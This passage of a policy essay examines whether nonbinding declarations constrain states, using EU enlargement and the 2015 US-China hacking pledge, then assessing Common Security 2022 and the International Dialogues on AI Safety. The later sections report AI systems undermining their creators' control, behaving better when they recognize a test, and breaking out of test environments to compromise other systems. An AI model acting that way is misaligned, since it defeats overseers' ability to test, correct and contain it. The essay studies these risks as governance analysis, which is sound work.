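A norm's effect also depends on which states adopt it. Some states are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States, Russia and China all opposed the land mine ban and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and both norms spread anyway. Margarita Petrova argues that such norms can even spread because great powers oppose them, if campaigners and a group of leading states push hard enough. But a ban on mines does some good in every country that observes it, even if others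 do not. A norm about how to test the most capable AI models would do much less without the few countries where companies build them.

A state that rejects a norm may still show that the norm exists by justifying its refusal. The United States made an effort to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do without a growing norm against them. Such justifications are evidence of a norm but not of any change in behavior, and the two are easy to confuse when reading diplomatic statements about AI.

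### Offices, meetings and domestic advocates

Two other routes attract less attention because they involve no public confrontation. First, declarations often create offices and meetings. Office staff want to be useful, and officials must find something to report by the date of each meeting. Somebody also has to defend any decision to close an office or end a series of meetings. The staff bring the habits of their professions too. When Mediterranean countries set out to clean up their sea, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and then to fill them with other ecologists, which tilted later decisions toward the ecologists' views.

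However, an office that survives may still do very little, and a government that has lost interest can cut its funding more quietly than it can close the office. The office's budget, powers and access to information are better evidence of constraint than its existence.

The other route is through domestic politics. Legislators, officials and campaigners who already wanted a policy can point to a text their own government endorsed, as dissidents in the Soviet bloc did with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. This may get them further than citing a foreign example. No country adopted women's suffrage before 1930 without strong pressure from a movement at home. Norms about advanced AI are also at an early stage, so domestic advocates may matter more for now than anything other governments say. Their influence depends on their freedom to organize, which varies widely among the countries that sign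 AI declarations.

### Reasons to doubt all this

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no sacrifice and commits the sender to nothing. A government that plans to cheat has as much reason to promise restraint as one that plans to keep its word, so the listener learns very little from the promise. Cheap talk can still be useful when neither side gains by lying. Two governments that want to reach each other in an emergency will tell the truth about which telephone number to call. But a rival could gain by promising to slow down a weapons program and then breaking the promise.

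Defenders of entrapment can answer that a declaration which was easy for a government to sign becomes hard to go back on once somebody remembers it. This happened to the brakemen, but whether it happens to other governments has to be established case by case.

Even if governments mostly keep their promises, those promises may require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had found that states generally comply without enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little. They asked readers to imagine a school board member who doubts that orchestras need to rehearse. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes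 in both places and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, although the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

States choose which treaties to join, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that governments avoid promising anything difficult. Downs and colleagues proposed measuring an agreement by its "depth", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

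Their examples from arms control are agreements that required little restraint. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish those it was already building. The next agreement, SALT II, reduced the number of launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Economists concluded that the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the original agreement to protect the ozone layer, also required little restraint, because most of the early cuts in emissions came before countries had ratified it.

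They also used a simple model to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them together. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5 percent cut will hold if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s offers some historical support. It demanded a lot and had weak enforcement, and the signatories violated it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

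Downs and colleagues allowed that some later arms treaties might be deep agreements that held without enforcement, although the Soviet collapse makes those hard to judge. Their argument should apply more strongly to declarations, since a government that finds even a mild treaty too demanding can sign a declaration instead. The EU's enlargement is a partial answer to their argument, because the members signed a shallow text at Strasbourg and were negotiating over a deep one nine years later. This suggests looking at the sequence of texts as well as the first one.

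Vague wording can prevent that kind of sequence from starting. A challenger needs a contradiction to expose, and a promise to "promote trustworthy AI" is compatible with nearly anything a government might do. When diplomats cannot agree, they often choose words that each side can read in its own way. Schimmelfennig observed that a clear and consistent standard is much harder to evade.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

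These ideas can be tested with data on a nonbinding promise between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. There was no treaty, but the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit recorded the agreement.

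The pledge called for a bigger change from China than from the United States. American officials had accused China of economic espionage for commercial gain on a vast scale. At the press conference Obama said that the United States did not engage in it, so by his account the United States was promising to carry on as before. The two governments also set up a high-level dialogue, due to meet twice a year, to review how promptly each answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

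Nine months later, the security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covered 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. The report counted 262 break-ins by these groups into organizations' networks since early 2013, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gave three of the monthly figures.

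| Month | Successful intrusions | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | US indictment of five Chinese army officers in May |
| July 2015 | 40 | Reports of coming US sanctions in August and September; pledge on 25 September |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Chinese military reorganization under way since December 2015 |

Many people credited the pledge with the decline in Chinese economic cyber-espionage. In *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word. FireEye was more cautious, noting that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and that about half of the total fall had occurred by July 2015.

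Still, the timing is consistent with the pledge having had some effect. Intrusions fell by a little over 40 percent in the fifteen months before July 2015 and by almost 90 percent in the ten months after it. By Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart, there were fewer than ten a month from the fall of 2015 onward, so much of the steepest drop came within a few months of the summit. But the Obama administration was preparing sanctions at the same time. A week before Xi arrived, Obama said publicly that his government was readying measures that would strain relations if the problem continued. FireEye suspected that hackers may also have held back before the visit to avoid embarrassing Xi.

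Several other causes contributed to the decline over the longer period. FireEye had exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign state, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* described the indictments as part of the explanation. At home, Xi was centralizing control of hacking under the military and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. A FireEye analyst told FCW, in *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), that China was "recalculating" how to use espionage and had not given it up.

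FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected through its customers and products, and more skillful hackers would have left fewer traces. It also counted every kind of intrusion, whereas the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage and still allowed spying on a foreign ministry. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them gathered data on navigation software at an American technology company. Both an army and a manufacturer could use such software, so nobody could show that the theft broke the pledge without knowing who eventually received the data.

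The restraint did not last, whatever its cause. By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had broken the agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two men who, it said, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security in a hacking campaign against dozens of technology companies and government agencies. China denied the accusations. By then Donald Trump had replaced Obama and the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from accommodating the United States. American officials could still condemn the hacking as a breach of the pledge, but this did not stop it.

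### When entrapment should work

The two precedents suggest four conditions for a nonbinding declaration to constrain a state. The wording must be specific enough for a government to contradict, the breach must be visible, somebody must keep raising the matter, and the government must care about an audience that will notice. In the formula, the first three raise the chance of exposure, and the fourth makes exposure more damaging to the government.

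| Condition | EU enlargement | 2015 hacking pledge | A declaration on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | Firm promise of membership from 1993 | One forbidden act, defined partly by its motive | Possible, probably with fewer signatories |
| Audience the state cares about | Fellow members | Chiefly the US government | Likely among allies, doubtful between rivals |
| Visible breach | Open refusal at a summit | Hidden until investigators found it | Easy to see in budgets, hard to see in data centers |
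| Persistent challengers | Candidates, Germany, the Commission | US officials and security companies | Scientists, campaigners and smaller states |

Specific wording is the easiest condition for an AI declaration to meet, because the governments control it. They could promise, for example, to notify one another within 72 hours if a model escaped its developer's control, or to have an independent body test each new frontier model before release. But fewer governments would sign, because those unsure whether they could keep such promises would ask for weaker wording or decline to sign.

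Some promises are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a country has opened a testing institute or attended a summit. Checking whether one of its companies is secretly training a dangerous model would require verification that rivals have barely begun to arrange. Entrapment will therefore tend to work best on promises that are easy to check, which may not be the ones that matter most.

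The audience is the more serious problem. An EU member that broke its word to its partners had to meet them again the next month. The United States and China share no comparable community, and each expects the other to accuse it of bad faith. But both want the good opinion of third countries. China courts developing countries and the United States relies on allies, so a challenge from Brazil or Japan might embarrass either of them more than a challenge from its rival.

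But it's not obvious that Brazil or Japan would speak up. Poland had a strong reason to keep raising the question of membership, because it stood to become a member. A country that challenges a great power over AI safety risks its trade and its access to technology, but every country benefits if it succeeds. Holding states to their word is therefore a public good too, and countries will be tempted to leave it to others. Regular summits help by giving challengers an occasion and an audience, and campaigners with no trade to lose can do some of the challenging.

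### The behavior test

Since governments so often do what they would have done anyway, a later act that matches a declaration proves little by itself. Four questions can help to tell whether the declaration had anything to do with it:

1. Was the act costly to the government?
2. Did officials cite the declaration as a reason for it?
3. Did the act survive a change of government or interest?
4. Is there a simpler explanation?

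How much a state gives up matters because Downs and colleagues would expect easy acts from a state that has promised nothing difficult. A government can give up money, but it also gives something up when it lets foreign inspectors into a laboratory or holds back a product its companies want to sell.

An official's citation of a declaration is useful but inconclusive evidence that it influenced policy. Officials like to present decisions they had already made as fulfilling an international commitment, so a citation is stronger evidence if it comes from an internal debate or from an official who opposed the policy. A missing citation isn't conclusive either, because a government that gave way under pressure may prefer not to say so.

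The third question tests whether a state has made a lasting commitment or its interests only temporarily match the declaration. The EU kept moving toward enlargement through changes of government in Paris, London and Bonn. The restraint on hacking failed this test because it ended within about three years of the pledge. A declaration could still have caused a short-lived change, so failing this test is better evidence that the effect was limited than that there was none.

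Most claims about the influence of declarations are hard to support on the fourth question. Fear of sanctions can explain much of the fall in Chinese hacking without the pledge, and Schimmelfennig's case is stronger mainly because he looked for such an explanation and did not find one. Answering the question requires comparing a government's behavior after signing with its own behavior before, or with that of similar governments that did not sign. FireEye's count was valuable because it started more than two years before the pledge. If it had started in September 2015, the fall would have looked like a result of the pledge.

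## The Common Security 2022 report

No government signed *Common Security 2022*, the earliest of these texts, so none could later be accused of breaking a commitment to it. Any influence the report had on states came through campaigners who quoted it or officials who picked up its ideas.

Three organizations published the report: the Olof Palme International Center, which does the international work of the Swedish labor movement; the International Peace Bureau, a federation of peace groups; and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents unions worldwide. According to the Palme Center, the project grew out of a conversation in February 2020 between Anna Sundström, the center's secretary general, and Philip Jennings of the Peace Bureau, and had little money and few staff. The organizers held seven public webinars and consulted an advisory commission of 18 people. Its members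 included Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; Tong Zhao, a Chinese expert on nuclear policy; and Alexey Gromyko, who directs the Institute of Europe at the Russian Academy of Sciences. A footnote states that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of every commissioner.

The publishers chose April 2022 because Palme's commission had finished its own report forty years earlier. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, while they were still completing the text, and they added a passage calling the invasion a "catastrophic breakdown in common security" and urging a ceasefire. Sundström wrote in the foreword that some people would think it naive to talk about disarmament at such a time, but that the world needed such talk more than ever.

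The invasion was especially awkward because a Russian had helped to promote the idea. In *Common Security*, an October 2021 speech to a peace conference in Barcelona, Gromyko called security an "indivisible common good" that no country could obtain at the expense of others. He also listed NATO's decision to expand as the first of three shocks to Russia since the Cold War. That winter, Russian diplomats used the similar phrase "indivisible security" to demand that NATO stop expanding. Gromyko did not speak for the Kremlin, but common security requires each side to reassure the other, and a government can easily focus only on its rival's obligations.

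The report recommended deterring new military alliances and reassessing existing ones, but Sweden soon moved in the opposite direction. On 15 May 2022, 24 days after the launch, the governing Social Democrats, once led by Palme, decided to back joining NATO, as Rolander reported in *Sweden’s ruling social Democrats support joining NATO* (2022). Foreign minister Ann Linde, who had spoken at one of the project's webinars the previous November, signed the application two days later.

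### The six principles

The report replaced the 1982 commission's six principles with six of its own. In brief:

1. All people have a right to human security, meaning freedom from fear and from want.
2. Peace depends on trust between nations and between peoples.
3. Common security requires nuclear disarmament, strong limits on conventional weapons and lower military spending.
4. Many of the world's problems call for international cooperation and the rule of law.
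5. Dialogue and conflict prevention must replace force as a way of settling disputes.
6. Regulation and international law must extend to new military technologies, including those in cyberspace, outer space and "artificial intelligence".

The first principle changed the most. In 1982 it was the right of nations to security, and Palme's commission dealt almost entirely with states and their armed forces. The new report covers the security of people as well, and it counts climate change, pandemics, inequality and the decline of democracy among the threats to them. It reports that 11 of the 15 countries facing the worst ecological threats were in conflict.

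This made the idea broader but also looser. A virus has no government to reassure, and pandemics and climate change are largely free-riding problems.

The 2022 list also omits the 1982 principle that security "cannot be attained through military superiority", although the rest of the report clearly opposes military competition. This may be the 1982 principle most relevant to AI, since governments that race to build advanced systems often do so because they believe a lead will keep them safe.

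### What it says about AI

Very little of the report is about AI. The introduction lists nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as existential threats, but not AI. AI comes up in the sixth principle, two of the 25 recommendations and a short passage on militarization.

Recommendation 4.2 would prohibit autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a human decision, so that "humans keep control over weapons and armed conflict". Recommendation 4.3 would prohibit automated systems for the command and control of nuclear weapons. A related proposal would ban cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and separate those systems from the ones that control conventional weapons.

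The passage on militarization in Common Security 2022 argues that algorithms cannot reliably tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, and that letting them kill people without human control violates basic principles of law and morality. It also warns that automation leaves less time for decisions, so nobody may recognize a false alarm before a weapon hits. This last point comes closest to the reasoning of later AI declarations, because a machine that starts a war by mistake endangers its owner as well as the enemy.

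Otherwise the report treats AI as a kind of weapon. It came out seven months before ChatGPT, and it does not discuss the possibility that a civilian model could help someone make a virus or escape its developer's control. The main text never calls AI safety a global public good. The phrase "global public goods" appears only in an annex, in a quotation from a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General that isn't about AI.

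The project's organizers did not revise this view after ChatGPT's release, at least at first. In May 2023, Sundström and Lindh published a condensed version of the report in *Towards a New Agenda for Peace and Common Security*. It kept the recommendation to ban autonomous weapons but dropped the one to ban automated nuclear command, and it never mentioned AI by name.

The AI declarations that began in 2023 share the report's premise that rivals must cooperate against a shared danger, but none of the main ones appears to cite it. Both probably draw on Cold War arms control, a likely model for anyone who wants rivals to cooperate on a dangerous technology. The declarations mostly call for testing and shared research, while the report calls for prohibitions.

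Most of its readers seem to have been people who already worked for peace. The project's website, Common Security, offers the text in six languages, including Russian and Chinese, and an environmental law journal printed a lightly edited version by Sundström. A week after the launch, peace groups in the United States and Canada held a *Webinar on Common Security 2022*, where Zhao and Gromyko spoke.

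### What became of its proposals

Several of the recommendations were specific enough to check. One was a "Helsinki II process" in 2025, fifty years after the Helsinki Final Act. In the Final Act, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed on principles for European security. That agreement led to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and the United States.

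The idea of a new Helsinki meeting was older than the report. As Wake recounts in *Marking 50 Years Since the Helsinki Final Act* (2026), Finland's president raised the possibility in 2021 of holding a summit in 2025. After the invasion, Finland concentrated on joining NATO and supporting Ukraine, and talk of a summit ended. The Finns instead planned a commemoration that did not need every member's consent and that would include leaders like Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, but not Vladimir Putin. It took place on 31 July 2025. One result was a fund for voluntary contributions to the OSCE, whose members had not agreed on a budget since 2021. The fund may be useful, but a meeting without Russia's leader did little to put common security into practice.

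The report also called for a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament in 2023 or 2024, where states would promise to cut military spending by 2 percent a year. World military spending was $2.1 trillion in 2021, so the first cut would have been about $42 billion. Spending has risen since, and the session has not taken place. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly had already held such sessions in 1978, 1982 and 1988, and only the first produced a final document. The Assembly has been calling for a fourth since 1995.

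The International Peace Bureau's later appeal, *Civil society statement on calling for the commencement of preparations*, criticized "perpetual consultations" and asked for a preparatory committee by 2025. That year the Assembly again adopted a resolution on convening the session, without a vote. In March 2026 the announcement for a discussion of the earlier sessions, *Accessing the legacy of the Special Sessions of the General Assembly* (2026), still described a fourth as "elusive", and governments had not set a date.

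The proposed ban on autonomous weapons has far more support, and campaigners had sought one for about a decade before the report. In 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. But Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. A binding rule was up for discussion in November 2026, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva.

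*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described the week's talks. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia and the United States weakened the draft, and by about 3:30 on Saturday morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone. Members agreed only to work on an "instrument", without settling its legal force. Løvold clearly favors a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the convention's 128 members will keep talking until 2028.

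States are more divided over automated nuclear command. A 2025 resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will lists the nuclear powers the United States, Britain, France and Russia as having requested votes on it. In November 2024, the United States and China had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is close in spirit to recommendation 4.3 but prohibits nothing.

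Little can be credited to the report under the behavior test. No government has yet accepted a demanding obligation of the kind it recommended in these four proposals. Neither Wake nor Løvold mentions the report in explaining what states did, and each proposal had earlier and better-known supporters. Sweden did take on a demanding obligation by deciding to join NATO, but that decision went against the report, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains it.

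### Common security and the AI race

The report's reasoning has fared better than its proposals, though often without the name "common security". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an August 2026 essay by Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, criticized President Donald Trump's talk of winning an AI race. It argued that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that this shared interest in survival could make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on an online forum, applied similar reasoning to the leading country, arguing that rivals will see it as a threat unless they have adequate assurances, and may even consider attacking before it gets too far ahead. The post recommended verifiable cooperation early on, which would protect the leader too.

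Sceptics answer that sharing a danger does not make states willing to cooperate. In January 2026, the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argued that everyone shares the risk of extinction from AI, but only the winner of the race gains supremacy. A state that considers losing worse than a high chance of catastrophe will therefore keep racing.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose two rivals can each race or hold back. A disaster would lower each one's payoff by 10. The probability of disaster is 30 percent if both race, 20 percent if only one does, and zero if neither does. Losing the race lowers a rival's payoff by 4, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

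A state that expects its rival to race will race too. By holding back it would lose 6, made up of 2 for its share of the risk and 4 for certain defeat. By racing it would lose 5, even before counting the value of winning. If it expects its rival to hold back, racing alone would still expose it to a risk worth 2, so it has a reason to race only if winning is worth more than 2. Common security works when winning is worth less than that, because two states that trust each other can both hold back. Above 2, each is tempted to cheat even if it is sure the other won't, so they need inspections and penalties as well as trust.

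Greminger's argument applies if the prize is small compared with the danger, and the Lowy Institute's applies if the prize is very large. Governments seem to be acting as if it is large. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) described two "barely controlled" races in June 2026, one among companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

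The history of the original idea partly supports the sceptics. Barry Blechman, an American expert who worked with Palme's commission, recalled that arms control groups in the United States welcomed its report while the political establishment did not. Diplomats could use the idea only after the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted it. Mikhail Gorbachev spoke of its importance in March 1986, and Hans Dahlgren, a former assistant to Palme, remembered Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan later using almost the same words as the commission. Both recollections come from people who worked on the 1982 report. The Olof Palme International Center concedes that governments never acted on most of the report's recommendations.

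## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

*Common Security 2022* came from campaigners who knew disarmament well but had little to say about AI. Eighteen months after its publication, a group of computer scientists took up the same problem, starting from AI rather than disarmament. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened them at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, also of Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four more have followed, most recently in London in April 2026.

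### Who attends, and why they agree

More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the first meeting, in October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded. Nineteen people signed the statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. At the second meeting, in Beijing, 24 people signed. Thirteen were from the Chinese side, including the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed the third and fourth statements, but nobody from OpenAI or Google signed any of the first four, according to the lists IDAIS publishes.

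A nonprofit called the Safe AI Forum now organizes the meetings with local partners. The participants talk for two or three days and agree on a text, which they have usually gone on to present to people in government. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to IDAIS.

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, described "remarkable agreement" there. The agreement is less remarkable because the organizers choose the guests, and a guest who dislikes the text can leave without signing it. Diplomats, by contrast, need instructions from home, and where governments decide by consensus, one refusal is enough to block a text.

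Most governments also have different priorities from the scientists who meet to discuss AI safety, who already put safety first. Before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, officials collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

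### From Oxford to London

The first statement already called AI safety "a global public good" and said that public and private money should support it. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement from CHAI, Russell's research center, printed the statement in English and Chinese. The Chinese version used a phrase that means "common interest", which is a weaker claim because people can have a common interest in something that an owner can withhold. The Chinese text first used the economists' term for "public good" a year later, in Venice.

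The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centers and require independent audits. They wanted developers to shut down any system that crossed certain red lines, along with every copy of it, but nobody knows how to do that once people have downloaded an open-weight model. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

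In March 2024 the Beijing meeting said where the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI system from:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
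- autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

These lines are much more specific than a promise to "promote trustworthy AI", but a government could still argue over what "unduly" and "substantially" mean. The line on self-improvement also has a large gap, because it permits a company to have its models design their successors as long as staff approve and help. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research. They could probably do so without crossing the Beijing line.

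The cyberattack line may already have proved harder to respect. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which noted that several organizations had disclosed cases in which their models broke out of test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Whether any of these cases crossed the line depends on how much damage counts as serious.

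The theme of the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, was AI safety as a global public good, and the focus shifted to enforcement. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, concentrated on deception. Its signatories said that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them and were inclined to do so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* pointed out that earlier statements had mostly placed such dangers in the future. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, and research on systems designed from the start to be safe.

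The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days of discussion about attacks by people who use AI. The signatories predicted that within a year criminals, terrorists and others with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had before, and they expected biological misuse to follow. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release, under a "legal compact" as well as voluntary promises. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

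The English text that Tsinghua AIR (2026) reproduced calls on states to recognize a "common threat" and never uses the phrase "public good". Rivals may find a common threat more persuasive, because both can fear a criminal gang without trusting each other. The statement also recommends that each leading country build its own capacity to test models for cyberattack skills, which avoids the risk that joint tests would expose a country's defenses. Separate testing could still lead back to rivalry, since a government that learns what a model can do to a power grid may want to use that capability.

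### What Venice asked governments to build

The Venice meeting sought ways to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three proposals that together would demand far more of governments than most official declarations on AI do.

**Emergency preparedness.** Each government would give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. Developers would register their most capable models with it, disclose what they know about those models and report incidents. The authority would also set tripwires, warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of virus-making skill, its developer might have to halt the release and call the authority that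 day. A contingency plan would specify who may order a data center to shut down and which foreign officials to warn.

An international body would bring these authorities together and check that each country had adopted the minimum measures. The scientists suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. This is meant to deter free-riding, much like the threat of trade restrictions in the ozone agreement. It would work only if the largest markets took part, including the United States and China.

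Parts of this exist in late 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and to report serious incidents involving the riskiest models. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Since 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services they offer to the public, although its regulators have focused largely on content. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that a rough consensus is forming around using computing power to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and cites South Korea's law as an example.

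International incident reporting has hardly begun. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but the 420 scientists who wrote a month later still asked for an international body to record containment failures.

Today a regulator who wants to stop a release generally has to show that the model is dangerous. The safety assurance framework proposed in the Venice statement would instead require developers of the most capable systems to show that those systems are safe. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent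 auditors would need access to the company's staff, systems and records. A government could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model any further. Monitoring would continue after release, and the system would shut itself down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

A simple calculation shows why the scientists thought testing was not enough. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a model gives dangerous help less than once in a million requests. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get such help and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need about three million attempts, and the result would apply only to requests like the ones they tried. The calculation would be worthless if the model recognized the test and behaved better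 during it, which is why the evidence discussed in Shanghai was so damaging to this proposal. A safety case needs a reason to expect good behavior beyond a good test record, and nobody yet has a reliable way to supply one for the most advanced models.

To run such a system, a government would need specialists who can find the flaws in a developer's argument and the legal power to stop a company in the middle of an expensive training run. Current rules require much less. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks, but not to prove safety to a regulator before release. In China, 22 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments by July 2025, but Concordia AI found their accounts of how they carried out these commitments "relatively generic". Even testing by friendly rivals is difficult to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott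 and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models.

**Independent research on verification.** The third proposal was for global funds to support research into safety and into ways to check developers' and states' claims about it. The methods might include audits, software that records training runs, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The scientists wanted many governments and philanthropists to contribute, so that no single funder could influence the results, and they wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research. That target was vaguer than the one-third share in the Oxford and Beijing statements, and perhaps more realistic.

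A government could take this step just by paying for it, without passing a law or inspecting anybody, but governments have not paid on anything like this scale. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about research that anticipates misuse of AI, and concluded that funding falls short of the need. Singapore has come closer to the cooperative spirit of the proposal. Its government brought scientists together in April 2025 and May 2026, but these meetings produced a list of research priorities, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, rather than a fund.

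Better verification methods would still leave some disputes unsettled. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua, argued that Chinese, American and other scientists should develop verification together, but called it naive to think this could remove all politics from the technology. People would still have to decide where to draw the red lines and whose data to use in the tests.

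### The Manhattan Declaration

Later in the month of the Venice meeting, 21 researchers and policy experts signed a different text at the UN in New York. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was the work of Bengio and Alondra Nelson, an American social scientist. Its main concern is a shared scientific understanding of what AI can do and what risks it carries. That is why Blomquist and colleagues took scientific knowledge to be its public good, but the phrase "public good" appears only in the third of its ten points, "Fostering AI as a global public good", which is about using AI for health, education and other development goals.

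Bengio and three others signed both this text and the Venice statement. It is consistent to want both safety research and useful AI for everyone. But an official could now quote the same scientists in support of either goal, and sharing AI is the more popular goal among governments that have little of it.

The Manhattan signatories came from a wider range of countries, including India, Senegal, Morocco and South Korea, and they asked for much less. Most of the commitments apply to the signatories themselves, such as prioritizing research on AI alignment and practicing open science. They asked governments only to engage with scientists. The text contains no thresholds, registration requirements or red lines. It's hard to say whether the broader group caused the softer wording.

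### Traces in official policy

The participants' other jobs gave them their best access to governments. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned. According to its 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's AI safety institute, signed in Beijing and Venice, and a senior official of Singapore's digital regulator joined him in Venice. Singapore held its first scientific exchange seven months after the Venice meeting. The dialogue may have encouraged it, but Singapore is a small country that wants to be useful to both Washington and Beijing, which was reason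 enough to host an exchange.

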